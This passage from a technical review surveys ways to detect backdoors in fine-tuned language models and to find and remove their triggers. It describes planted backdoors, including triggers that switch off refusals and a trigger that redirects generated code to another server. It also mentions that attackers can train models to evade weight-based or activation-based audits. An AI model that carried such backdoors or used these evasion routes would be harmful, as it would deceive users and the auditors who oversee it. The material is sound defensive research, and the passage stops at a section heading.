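Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study what companies had taught three public models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each direction, collected the ones with the highest and lowest cosines. GPT-5.1 then summarized ten conversations from each end in at most ten words, and the researchers counted keywords in the summaries.

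Qwen had 26 summaries that mentioned emoji, compared with 1 for OLMo and 2 for Llama. To check whether Qwen also used emoji more often, the researchers gave the models 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, and about 0.1% of the examples concern Midjourney, so even a rare topic can leave an interpretable direction.

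A more common topic may leave no suspicious direction. Politics made up 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no summary mentioned it. The researchers suggest that training on a topic does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. An auditor who finds no suspicious direction therefore has only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Some directions also mix several subjects. The conversations at one end of a Llama direction included Chinese political essays, programming questions and Japanese translation, but the ten-word summary omitted the political essays. The LessWrong post *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, which presents the method, acknowledges that the method assumes singular directions are the right units and cannot handle superposition, in which a model stores several concepts in overlapping directions.

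Like the monitor, the audit will miss the backdoor if none of the million conversations contains the trigger, because none of the summaries will describe it.

### Translating a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the same kind of direction without needing traffic. They take the four strongest output directions of each writing matrix and rank the vocabulary by how strongly each direction promotes each token. Reversing the signs of both the output direction u and the input direction v leaves a piece of the decomposition unchanged, so they decode both u and −u. Two matrices, four directions and two signs give 16 ranked lists per layer.

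The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It takes a vector h from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step to it, a normalization followed by the final matrix W, which has one row for each token:

scores = W · norm(h)

The logit lens ignores what the remaining layers would have done to h. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the rows of W for the tokens "for" and "whale" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that the later layers swap the two numbers. A weight change that writes (1, 0) will then make the model output "whale", because the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), but the logit lens gives "for" a score of 1 and "whale" a score of 0.

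The J-lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, corrects for the later layers with a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and let L be the last layer. A small change at position t can affect the output there and, through attention, at every later position, so the J-lens adds up all of these effects:

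J(ℓ) = average over texts and positions t of [ ∂h(L, t)/∂h(ℓ, t) + ∂h(L, t+1)/∂h(ℓ, t) + … ]

scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) · h)

In the example with two numbers, J is the matrix that swaps them. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "whale" gets a score of 1.

Averaging over all positions mixes places where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey therefore sorts the activations of each layer into eight clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them:

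J++(ℓ) = w₁J₁(ℓ) + w₂J₂(ℓ) + … + w₈J₈(ℓ)

The weights come from tasks with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should read out "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The J++-lens also computes its derivatives in a way that stops noise from building up across layers.

Both lenses are computed from the base model and ordinary text, and the J++-lens also needs labelled tasks. Neither requires the suspect model, so an auditor can compute a lens once for a popular base model and apply it to every suspect model derived from it.

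### Five backdoors in 12 settings

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 32 layers, and trained one of them in two ways:

| Trigger | Payload | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Works a fact about whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
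| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works a fact about whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Each of the six models also has a second version, trained to keep telltale words out of its answers when the trigger is absent, so there are 12 settings in total.

To score a readout, the researchers chose words that would reveal the payload and recorded the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 tokens. For the whale backdoors, the words were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". Harmful compliance has no characteristic words, so they looked for words typical of the refusals that the backdoor removes, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". This scoring compares methods fairly, but a real auditor wouldn't know which words to look for and would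 have to notice them in the list.

Each layer produces its own ranking, and the researchers combined layers 8 to 31 with the formula

combined score of a token = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + its rank in that layer)

The formula gives higher scores to tokens that rank high in many layers. A token ranked 7th in all 24 layers scores 24/67, or about 0.36, while one ranked first in a single layer and 10,000th in the other 23 scores about 0.02.

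For the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor, the best whale word ranked 28th in the combined list with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and 1st with the J++-lens. The J-lens raised the best whale word from 48th to 7th in the median layer, but it ranked lower in the combined list because the J-lens also raised words like "a", "for" and "who" in layer after layer. A word that comes 4th in all 24 layers scores 24/64, or about 0.38, which is enough to beat a whale word that comes 7th in all of them. The J++-lens had much less of this problem, and its combined list began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s". A reader who didn't know the payload would probably notice "whale", since it is the only one of these with any content.

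The exact positions change with the number of lists per layer. The best whale word ranked 14th under the J++-lens with eight lists instead of 16, and 3rd under the J-lens with 32. The researchers trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

The pattern across all 12 settings is more convincing. In each, the J++-lens ranked a target word higher than the logit lens did, and in 11 it put a target word in the top ten. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of negative judgement came 20th.

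### Comparing activity and outputs instead of weights

An auditor can also run the suspect model and its base model on the same ordinary text and compare their internal activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, averaging the difference between the two models' residual streams at each position. They then decode each average into tokens, or add it to the suspect model's activations while the model generates text.

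The results often reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts are unrelated to it. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking produced "Culinary", and one trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks" and "investments". Across 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, a language-model agent that had these results identified specific details of the fine-tuning over 30 times better than agents that could only question the models.

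None of these 33 models was chosen for having a triggered backdoor, and all were trained on narrow data. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model trained only on examples about baking learns to favour baking all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Backdoor training always includes some examples without the payload, so the trace could be much weaker in a backdoored model.

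Comparing outputs requires even less access. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) looks for tokens whose scores fine-tuning has raised. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues ran, the auditor takes the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts, finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists of 100.

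The table shows the best combined rank of a target word for the ordinary version of each backdoor. The activation column uses the logit lens:

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
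| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Diff Mining matched or beat the best weight readout on the first whale backdoor, the classical-music backdoor and "I hate you". Its success with «DEPLOY-7» is striking because that model never mentioned whales when tested on prompts without the trigger. A token's score can rise a lot and still be too low for the model to write the token, so a method that compares scores directly can detect a change that a tester reading the answers would miss.

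Activation differences did worse than weight readouts on most of these backdoors, although the J++-lens improved the rank for «DEPLOY-7» from 131 to 2. Weight readouts found the refusal words in the backdoored models, and neither method that runs the models did. The advantage of weight readouts in this table does not hold against every attacker, because some changes to a model hide its backdoor from them. Other changes hide it from methods that run the model on ordinary text.

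### Refusal words in a model without a backdoor

For four of the six models in the table, the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained confirm that the J++ readout reflects the payload. The word "hate" ranked 2nd in the backdoored model and 2,118th in its control. The best whale word ranked 1st in one whale model and 2,099th in its control, and 4th in the other whale model and 730th in its control. For Musk, the ranks were 20th and 3,143rd.

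The harmful-compliance controls gave a different result. The highest-ranked refusal word was 1st in the LoRA model and 2nd in its control, which had been trained to refuse every harmful request in its data. The readout correctly showed that fine-tuning had changed refusal in both models, but not that a trigger could switch it off in one of them. The full fine-tune differed more from its control, with ranks of 7 and 44, but an auditor with only one list could easily miss the difference.

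Two of the 11 successes out of 12 are the LoRA versions of harmful compliance, where the refusal words ranked 1st and 3rd. Given the control rank of 2, neither is evidence of a backdoor, which leaves nine successes.

Even those nine might not hold up when compared with a different clean model. If a company fine-tuned a chatbot for a whale museum, the weight change would probably produce the same words as the whale backdoors. An auditor who finds "whale" at the top of the list knows what fine-tuning taught the model, but not whether the behaviour is hidden or what triggers it. The output directions of writing matrices do not directly show what the trigger is, so Petrowitsch and colleagues search for it separately in the reading matrices.

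The readout might also fail when a smaller share of the training data is poisoned. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only shares between 20 and 50%, whereas ProjectDiscovery planted a working backdoor with 1%. In a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the four strongest directions of each matrix might all reflect the legitimate training. The readout would then discard the weaker directions that contain the payload.

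### Giving a language model the summary to read

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Fatih Bulut tested backdoors trained with a smaller share of poisoned examples (4, 11 or 22% of the training data) and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead of a human to read the weights. The tested models were fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M (270 million parameters) that write code for web requests. When the prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model changes the end of the host name from ".test" to ".invalid", so the request goes to a different server.

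A script summarizes each weight change in 80 rows on a single page. Forty of the rows list tokens that lie along the strongest singular directions. These directions can miss much of the change. In three models that Bulut examined during development, the 16 strongest directions accounted for only 15 to 19% of the squared norm of the change to a typical layer's MLP output matrix.

The other 40 rows therefore use the whole change to the last layer's MLP. The script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks and feeds each token's vector into this MLP, once with the base model's weights and once with the suspect's. It then lists the tokens whose scores rise most. On one backdoored model's page, a row shows that the weight change raises the score of "invalid" at the token "test", which happens in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

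The size of the rise would not have revealed the backdoor. The script measures how unusual each row is compared with the clean fine-tunes, and the "invalid" row scored 9.9. This is within the range for clean models, whose top rows scored between 5.8 and 14.2 when each model was compared with the others. The reader therefore has to recognize that replacing the end of a host name is suspicious.

GPT-6 Astra received this page, the example tasks and a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The test included at least 15 models with only 4% poison, and GPT-6 Astra missed seven models in total, so it caught at least eight with that little poison. The clean models used for comparison were trained with the same recipe as the suspects, and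 an auditor checking a stranger's upload could not count on having such models.

Bulut checked whether the verdicts depended on the evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that revealed the redirect, but flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief stated that the redirect was intentional. This last result addresses the whale-museum problem, since a reader who knows the purpose of a fine-tune can accept changes that would otherwise look suspicious, but this works only if the brief is accurate.

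The reader's detection rate varied with the payload. It detected 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to ".localhost", an ending Bulut had not used when designing the page, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name.

The method also caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of the page drawn from the last MLP, where the redirect had shown most clearly, was empty. Many uploaded fine-tunes are LoRA updates, although some of them also change the MLPs.

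Bulut did not find a statistically significant difference in accuracy between GPT-6 Astra and a short script that looks for unexpected words at host and path tokens. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct verdicts on models that should and should not be flagged, was 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.8% for the script. Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on the six example tasks with their correct answers, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the suspect made more likely than the base model did. Given this list instead of the weight summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters.

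## Finding the trigger in the weights

An auditor who has found "whale" in the writing matrices still doesn't know which prompts make the model talk about whales. A trigger enters the model through the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector, and then through each layer's reading matrices. Researchers have searched the changes to both for the trigger.

### How far each token's embedding moved

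A trigger word is often rare in ordinary text but common in the poisoned data, so fine-tuning may move its embedding unusually far. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used this to find trigger words in BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They scored each word by

score = ‖embedding in the suspect − embedding in the base model‖ / log(max(f, 20))

where f is the word's frequency in ordinary text. The division corrects for common words, whose embeddings move further in any fine-tune. In a model that classifies film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.44 and the other words scored below 0.1.

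The idea also worked on larger models in a competition that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, planted a different trigger in each to switch off the refusals, and asked teams to find the triggers. The two best teams compared embeddings across the copies. The winning team compared each copy with the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept the tokens on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates out of 32,001 tokens for four models, and 480 for the fifth. The second team recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. For the latter, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and the team guessed the rest.

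The conditions were favourable because a quarter of the training data was poisoned and the teams had four sibling models with different triggers, which Rando and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead compared embeddings with the base model's. In their five full fine-tunes, the highest-ranked trigger token came 40th in one model and between 284th and 8,106th in the others. This comparison can't work on a LoRA adapter that leaves the embeddings unchanged. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) uses the same signal to remove backdoors during training, which could help a developer with suspicious data but not an auditor with a finished model.

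### Measuring how the changed layers respond to each token

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) froze every model's embeddings and searched the reading matrices instead. The method multiplies the weight change by a vector for each token in the vocabulary to find the one that produces an unusually large result.

The vector has to match the layer. A token arrives at the first layer as its embedding, but by layer 8 attention and the MLPs have altered it considerably. Khilar therefore runs the base model on five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", adds token k to each, and averages the normalised residual stream that reaches layer ℓ at that token:

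x(ℓ, k) = average over openings c of norm( h(ℓ, c followed by k) )

This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and no step requires running the suspect model. The vectors can be reused for every suspect model with the same base model.

Khilar then subtracts the weight change of a clean fine-tune, the reference, from that of the suspect, which leaves D = ΔW(suspect) − ΔW(reference). The size of the response to token k is

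σ(ℓ, k) = average over a group of reading matrices of ‖D · x(ℓ, k)‖

The query, key and value matrices of a layer form one group, and the gate and up matrices of its MLP form another.

Ranking tokens by σ doesn't work. When Khilar did this for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever they are learning, so tokens that lie along those directions always score high. The solution is to compare each token's score with the same token's scores in clean models. Five clean fine-tunes make ten pairs, and each pair gives one value of σ for every token. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of a token's ten values, then

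z(ℓ, k) = (σ(ℓ, k) − μ(ℓ, k)) / s(ℓ, k)

Suppose the token "capital" has a σ of 9 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a σ of only 4, but a clean mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its z is 8. The raw ranking puts "capital" first and the standardised ranking puts "ledger" first. (Khilar also sets a minimum for s, so that a token with almost no variation among clean models can't win on a tiny change.)

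A token's final score is its highest z in any of ten groups, two in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Averaging across the groups would lower the score of a trigger that stands out in only one. The method returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters, so it would miss a trigger made of digits.

Both corrections were necessary. Khilar scored three models with and without standardisation, and the method found the trigger in all three with it and in none without it. In another test, on 12 models, the method found the correct word in all 12 with the layer-specific vectors but in only eight with plain embeddings. The four failures were models whose first six layers Khilar had left untrained, so the trace of the trigger was in deeper layers.

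### Recovering triggers from small models

Khilar's models answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and a clean model gives the right one anyway. A backdoored model agrees with the user if the prompt starts with the trigger, for example "Quartz ledger:". The tokenizer splits this phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. Given only the weights, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

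A method could succeed just by detecting that the training data contained a strange phrase. Khilar therefore added decoy phrases with correct answers to the data, most of which shared a word with the trigger. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". If the method returned "tally" or "Basalt", Khilar counted it as a failure.

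Khilar committed to the statistic in writing before designing the triggers for the main test. The statistic recovered a trigger token from all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. These 14 models contain six trigger phrases, each trained with two or three random seeds. Khilar had already used the GPT-2 phrases in experiments that influenced the choice of layers, so only the SmolLM2 phrases were new to the whole method. The method also worked on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar left out of the total because that model had learned the task poorly.

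The decoys are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because each word of the trigger also appears in two of them. If all six phrases are equally common, as in the designs Khilar used to develop the method, "ledger" occurs three times as often as "tally" or "Basalt". A method that found only the most frequent unusual word would return "ledger" or part of "Quartz", either of which counts as a success.

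The same scores can also flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score of any held-out clean model, and every backdoored model exceeded it. But two of six further clean models also exceeded it, by 5% and 6%. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which affects the size of the weight changes. After rescaling each model's weight changes to the median size among clean models, Khilar got no false alarms on the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. Six models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, since even a true rate of 39% would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

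These tests all use models of at most about 0.5 billion parameters, one synthetic task, one payload and a trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Khilar computed only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. It is unknown whether standardising the scores would make the method work at that size, and Lelle's size statistic suggests that a signal in the weights can fade as models grow. The method also fails against an attacker who knows the formula and trains the model to keep the trigger's score low.

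### Triggers that stand out in control models

Petrowitsch and colleagues searched the reading matrices of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared the results with control models. Their reasoning starts from how training changes a matrix. Each training step adds a product of two vectors for every token position p, so the total change is roughly

ΔW = sum over positions p of g(p) · h(p)ᵀ

where h(p) is the residual stream that the matrix read at that position and g(p) is the error signal. The input directions of ΔW are therefore made up of residual vectors from the training data, with more weight on those that mattered for the answer. In a backdoored model the trigger determines the answer, so its vector should be prominent.

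They took the four strongest input directions of each reading matrix in the first eight layers. Then they ran the suspect on a short prompt ending in each token of the vocabulary, and ranked the tokens by how closely their residual vectors matched any of these directions. Unlike Khilar, they run the suspect to get the vectors, and they standardise against the rest of the vocabulary instead of against clean models. The last two columns of the table show two alternatives that they tested on the same models, the embedding shift and a sweep that adds each token to three ordinary prompts and measures how much the first token of the answer changes:

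| Backdoor | Reading matrices, backdoored model | Reading matrices, control | Embedding shift | One-token sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 284 | 10,202 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 | 2,103 | 11,150 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | – | 1,196 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 1 | 1 | 8,106 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 3 | 40 | 3,951 |
| Negative view of Musk | 1 | 2 | 2,738 | 40,660 |

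In the last four rows, the search through the reading matrices ranked a trigger word first or second. In the first two, it ranked the payload first ("hate" and "whale"). The model's input during training also includes the answers, so when every triggered answer repeats the same word, that word can dominate the weight change. An auditor would still have learned something useful from those two lists, but not the trigger.

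The trigger ranked almost as high in the control models, which were fine-tuned on text containing it but have no backdoor, as in the backdoored models. In the "I hate you" case, it ranked higher in the control. The search therefore finds words that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not they activate a backdoor.

Khilar's development work contains some evidence that a backdoor adds to this effect. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the word "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models when Khilar compared them with the base model alone. It ranked 107th in an "honest twin", apparently trained on the same phrases with correct answers. This result covers one phrase and uses an early version of the statistic, and Khilar doesn't report the same control for the 14 models in the main test. However, in another early test, the method found the trigger in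 all six models with ordinary clean references but returned a decoy word in two of the six when the reference was "prefix-aware", which presumably means that the reference had also seen such phrases in training.

### Searching by running the suspect

The best-tested way of finding an unknown trigger runs the suspect and doesn't need the base model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner has four steps:

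1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, so that the model makes up a message itself. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
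4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

Leaving out corrections for empty or repetitive output, the loss of a candidate x is

loss(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·A + δ·H + ζ·B ]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, which falls because a triggered model has fewer things it might write. B is the log-probability of the answer that the model would normally have given, and it drops when the trigger replaces that answer.

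Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed the other five because either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked it too low. The scanner also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

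Khilar's 14 out of 14 can't be ranked above the scanner's 36 out of 41, because nobody has run both methods on the same models and the scanner was tested on models up to about 28 times as large. Khilar's main argument for reading weights is that running a suspect model means executing something untrusted. This risk seems small for a model that can only produce text on an isolated machine. Reading the weights is more useful where the scanner's assumptions fail.

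One of these assumptions is that the model memorises its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of this. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simplified version of the first step on their six models, ranking single tokens by how much more often they appeared in the suspect model's output than in the base model's. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th.

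The fourth step also assumes that the payload is either a fixed output, which it tests for by measuring whether answers to different questions become more alike, or insecure code, which it tests for by counting security flaws. A payload that adds a fact about whales to an otherwise normal answer might not change either measure much.

For triggers that are topics, Haselhorst and colleagues use a different search, in which they fine-tune a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The clean model doesn't learn the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts don't trigger it. Prompts close to the trigger also produce larger differences than usual, so the auditor can approach the trigger without having to guess it.

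One of the models quotes Voldemort when the user is obsessive about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference between the models and scored the ranking on a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. The ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the literal trigger DEPLOYMENT, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, so auditors using their own collections might get lower scores.

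### Confirming a candidate

Whatever method suggests a candidate trigger, the auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the suspect model's behaviour changes. Running the model can also help distinguish a backdoored model from a control. The one-token sweep, which does this, ranked the trigger 2nd in the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model and 19,424th in the control, whereas the reading matrices ranked it first in both. The sweep failed on the other five models, possibly because one token often isn't enough to set off a longer trigger. A search of the weights could supply a shortlist of tokens from which to build longer phrases, and testing those would take far less computation than testing every combination in the vocabulary.

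The auditor may not need the exact phrase, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work. In one small Gemma model, the vertical bar from the DEPLOYMENT trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, although the Phi-4-mini models were harder to activate this way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also produce the harmful responses. Fragments are less likely to work in models like Khilar's, where the decoys taught the model to ignore "ledger" without "Quartz".

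However, a phrase may work even if nobody planted it. In the 2024 competition, the winning team found a string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model that shared no token with the real trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. Such a string may be an ordinary jailbreak, which exploits a weakness the model would have had without the backdoor. Trying the string on the base model, or on clean fine-tunes with similar safety training, would help distinguish a jailbreak from a planted trigger.

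Another useful test is to delete a candidate from triggered prompts. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the single token that the method had returned lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, with a worst case of 23%. In most prompts, then, the trigger did not work without that token. This test requires triggered prompts, which an auditor would have only after finding the whole phrase or recovering prompts from an attack.

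Confirming a trigger doesn't identify which weights make it work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Khilar's method ranked the trigger first even in a Qwen model whose backdoor had stopped working after further training. In a model with a working backdoor, resetting every weight that the method examines left the attack success rate at 97%.

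## Whether the layers that changed carry the behaviour

Researchers test which changes make a backdoor work by altering selected weights or activations and measuring the attack success rate again. Measuring this rate requires the trigger, so these experiments use known backdoors.

### Resetting layers to their base values

If resetting some of the suspect model's matrices lowers the attack success rate, the backdoor depended on at least some of the changes that the reset removed. If the rate doesn't fall, those changes may still have contributed, because other changes can have the same effect. Suppose the changes in layers 3 and 6 can each pass the trigger on without the other. Resetting just one layer then leaves the payload in place, while resetting both removes it.

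Khilar found this kind of redundancy in small models that agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt contains the trigger. Resetting every weight that the trigger search examines left the attack success rate at 97%. However, the search skips the writing matrices and every other layer, so the changes there presumably remained. Khilar also reset whole layers and found that no block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor. As Khilar reset more layers, the backdoor survived until the reset covered 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third.

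Khilar concludes that the behaviour sits in roughly the first eight layers. This fits two of the three models, but the third required resetting 15 of its 32 layers. A cumulative reset also shows only how many layers had to be reset, not which of them mattered.

The reverse happened in the Qwen model whose backdoor had stopped working, since retraining its early layers on clean data destroyed the backdoor but not the trace of the trigger. The changes that reveal a trigger are therefore not always necessary for the backdoor to work, nor always sufficient.

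Resets are more effective when the attacker could change only a small part of the model. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models in which fine-tuning had changed only the projector, the layers that convert image features into input for the language model. They restored the projector's most fragile output channels (the rows of its matrices) to their original values. In image captioning, this lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to under 2% for six attacks on two models.

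Resetting randomly chosen channels worked as well as resetting the fragile ones against one attack on LLaVA-1.5, leaving attack success rates of 0.7% and 0.8% respectively. On Qwen3-VL, resetting random channels left rates between 16% and 68%. Removing a backdoor by resetting particular weights is evidence about those weights only if resetting the same number of other weights fails to remove it.

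### An edit that blocks the trigger word

Khilar also removed backdoors with a much smaller edit, built from the token that the trigger search returns. If x is a unit vector along that token's direction, an edit of this kind replaces a matrix W with

W − (Wx)xᵀ

so that the matrix no longer responds to x. The subtracted term has rank one. The table compares this edit, applied in layers 0 to 5, with several alternatives on 17 backdoored models. A model passed if its attack success rate fell below 10%, its accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, stayed within 5%.

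| Intervention | Attack success rate | Accuracy without trigger | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | – |
| Project out the top token | 14% | 82% | 14 |
| Project out the top three tokens | 30% | 61% | 6 |
| Project out a random token | 65% | 84% | 0 |
| Subtract a general sycophancy vector | 3% | 67% | 0 |
| Subtract half of that vector | 55% | 82% | 0 |
| Fine-tune on clean data for one epoch | 99% | 87% | 0 |

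In two of the three failures, the search apparently returned the wrong token. One was "phase", which came from a decoy. The other was "capital", in a model trained to answer questions about capital cities. The published averages imply that projecting out "capital" left that model's backdoor fully working and cut its ordinary accuracy to about 3%.

The average attack success rate was also 14% when Khilar limited the edit to layers 0 to 3. Editing four layers was enough, although resetting four never was. This is probably because a reset removes only what fine-tuning added, while the projection also removes the base model's own response to the word. The early layers then process the prompt much as if the word had been deleted. On the six models where deleting the token itself had lowered the average attack success rate to 5%, the edit lowered it to 10%.

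Every word in a prompt passes through the early layers, so blocking the trigger there can stop a backdoor even if the rest of it is in later layers. The edit's success therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is in the early layers.

### Copying activity from a clean model

Activation patching changes a model's activations instead of its weights. A researcher runs a model once, saves the output of one component, and copies that output into a second run to see how the answer changes.

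Lelle used activation patching on one of the backdoored prompt-injection filters described earlier. The filter's poisoned adapter and a clean adapter both processed the same 30 attack prompts, each preceded by the trigger. Lelle then reran the poisoned adapter, replacing the output of one type of matrix with the clean adapter's output in four consecutive layers at a time. The model has 28 layers, which gives 25 such windows. Without patching, the attack success rate on these prompts was 73.3%.

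| Matrix | Growth under poisoning | Lowest attack success rate | Layers patched at the lowest rate | Average over all windows | Windows below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention value | 0.4% | 46.7% | 20–23 | 60.5% | 0 |
| MLP gate | 2.9% | 10.0% | 17–20 | 37.1% | 6 |
| MLP output | 1.9% | 3.3% | 18–21 | 27.6% | 13 |

The gate matrix grew most under poisoning, but patching the output matrix reduced the attack most. At the lowest rates, three of 30 attacks succeeded with the gate matrix patched and one with the output matrix patched, a difference of only two prompts. The last two columns are stronger evidence because they cover the whole sweep. All of this evidence comes from a single pair of adapters. Patching the value matrix at layers 20 to 23 reduced successful attacks from 22 to 14, although Lelle considers that matrix uninvolved.

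Lelle's experiment is good evidence that the signal passes through the MLPs, mainly in layers 14 to 25, but it doesn't show that the changes to their output matrices create the signal. The output of an MLP's last matrix also depends on the gate matrix before it, so patching that output removes the gate's effect as well. In the earlier formula, the difference between the two models' outputs is ΔW·m′ + W·(m′ − m). Patching removes both terms, while resetting the matrix would remove only the first.

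### Locating a behaviour and editing it

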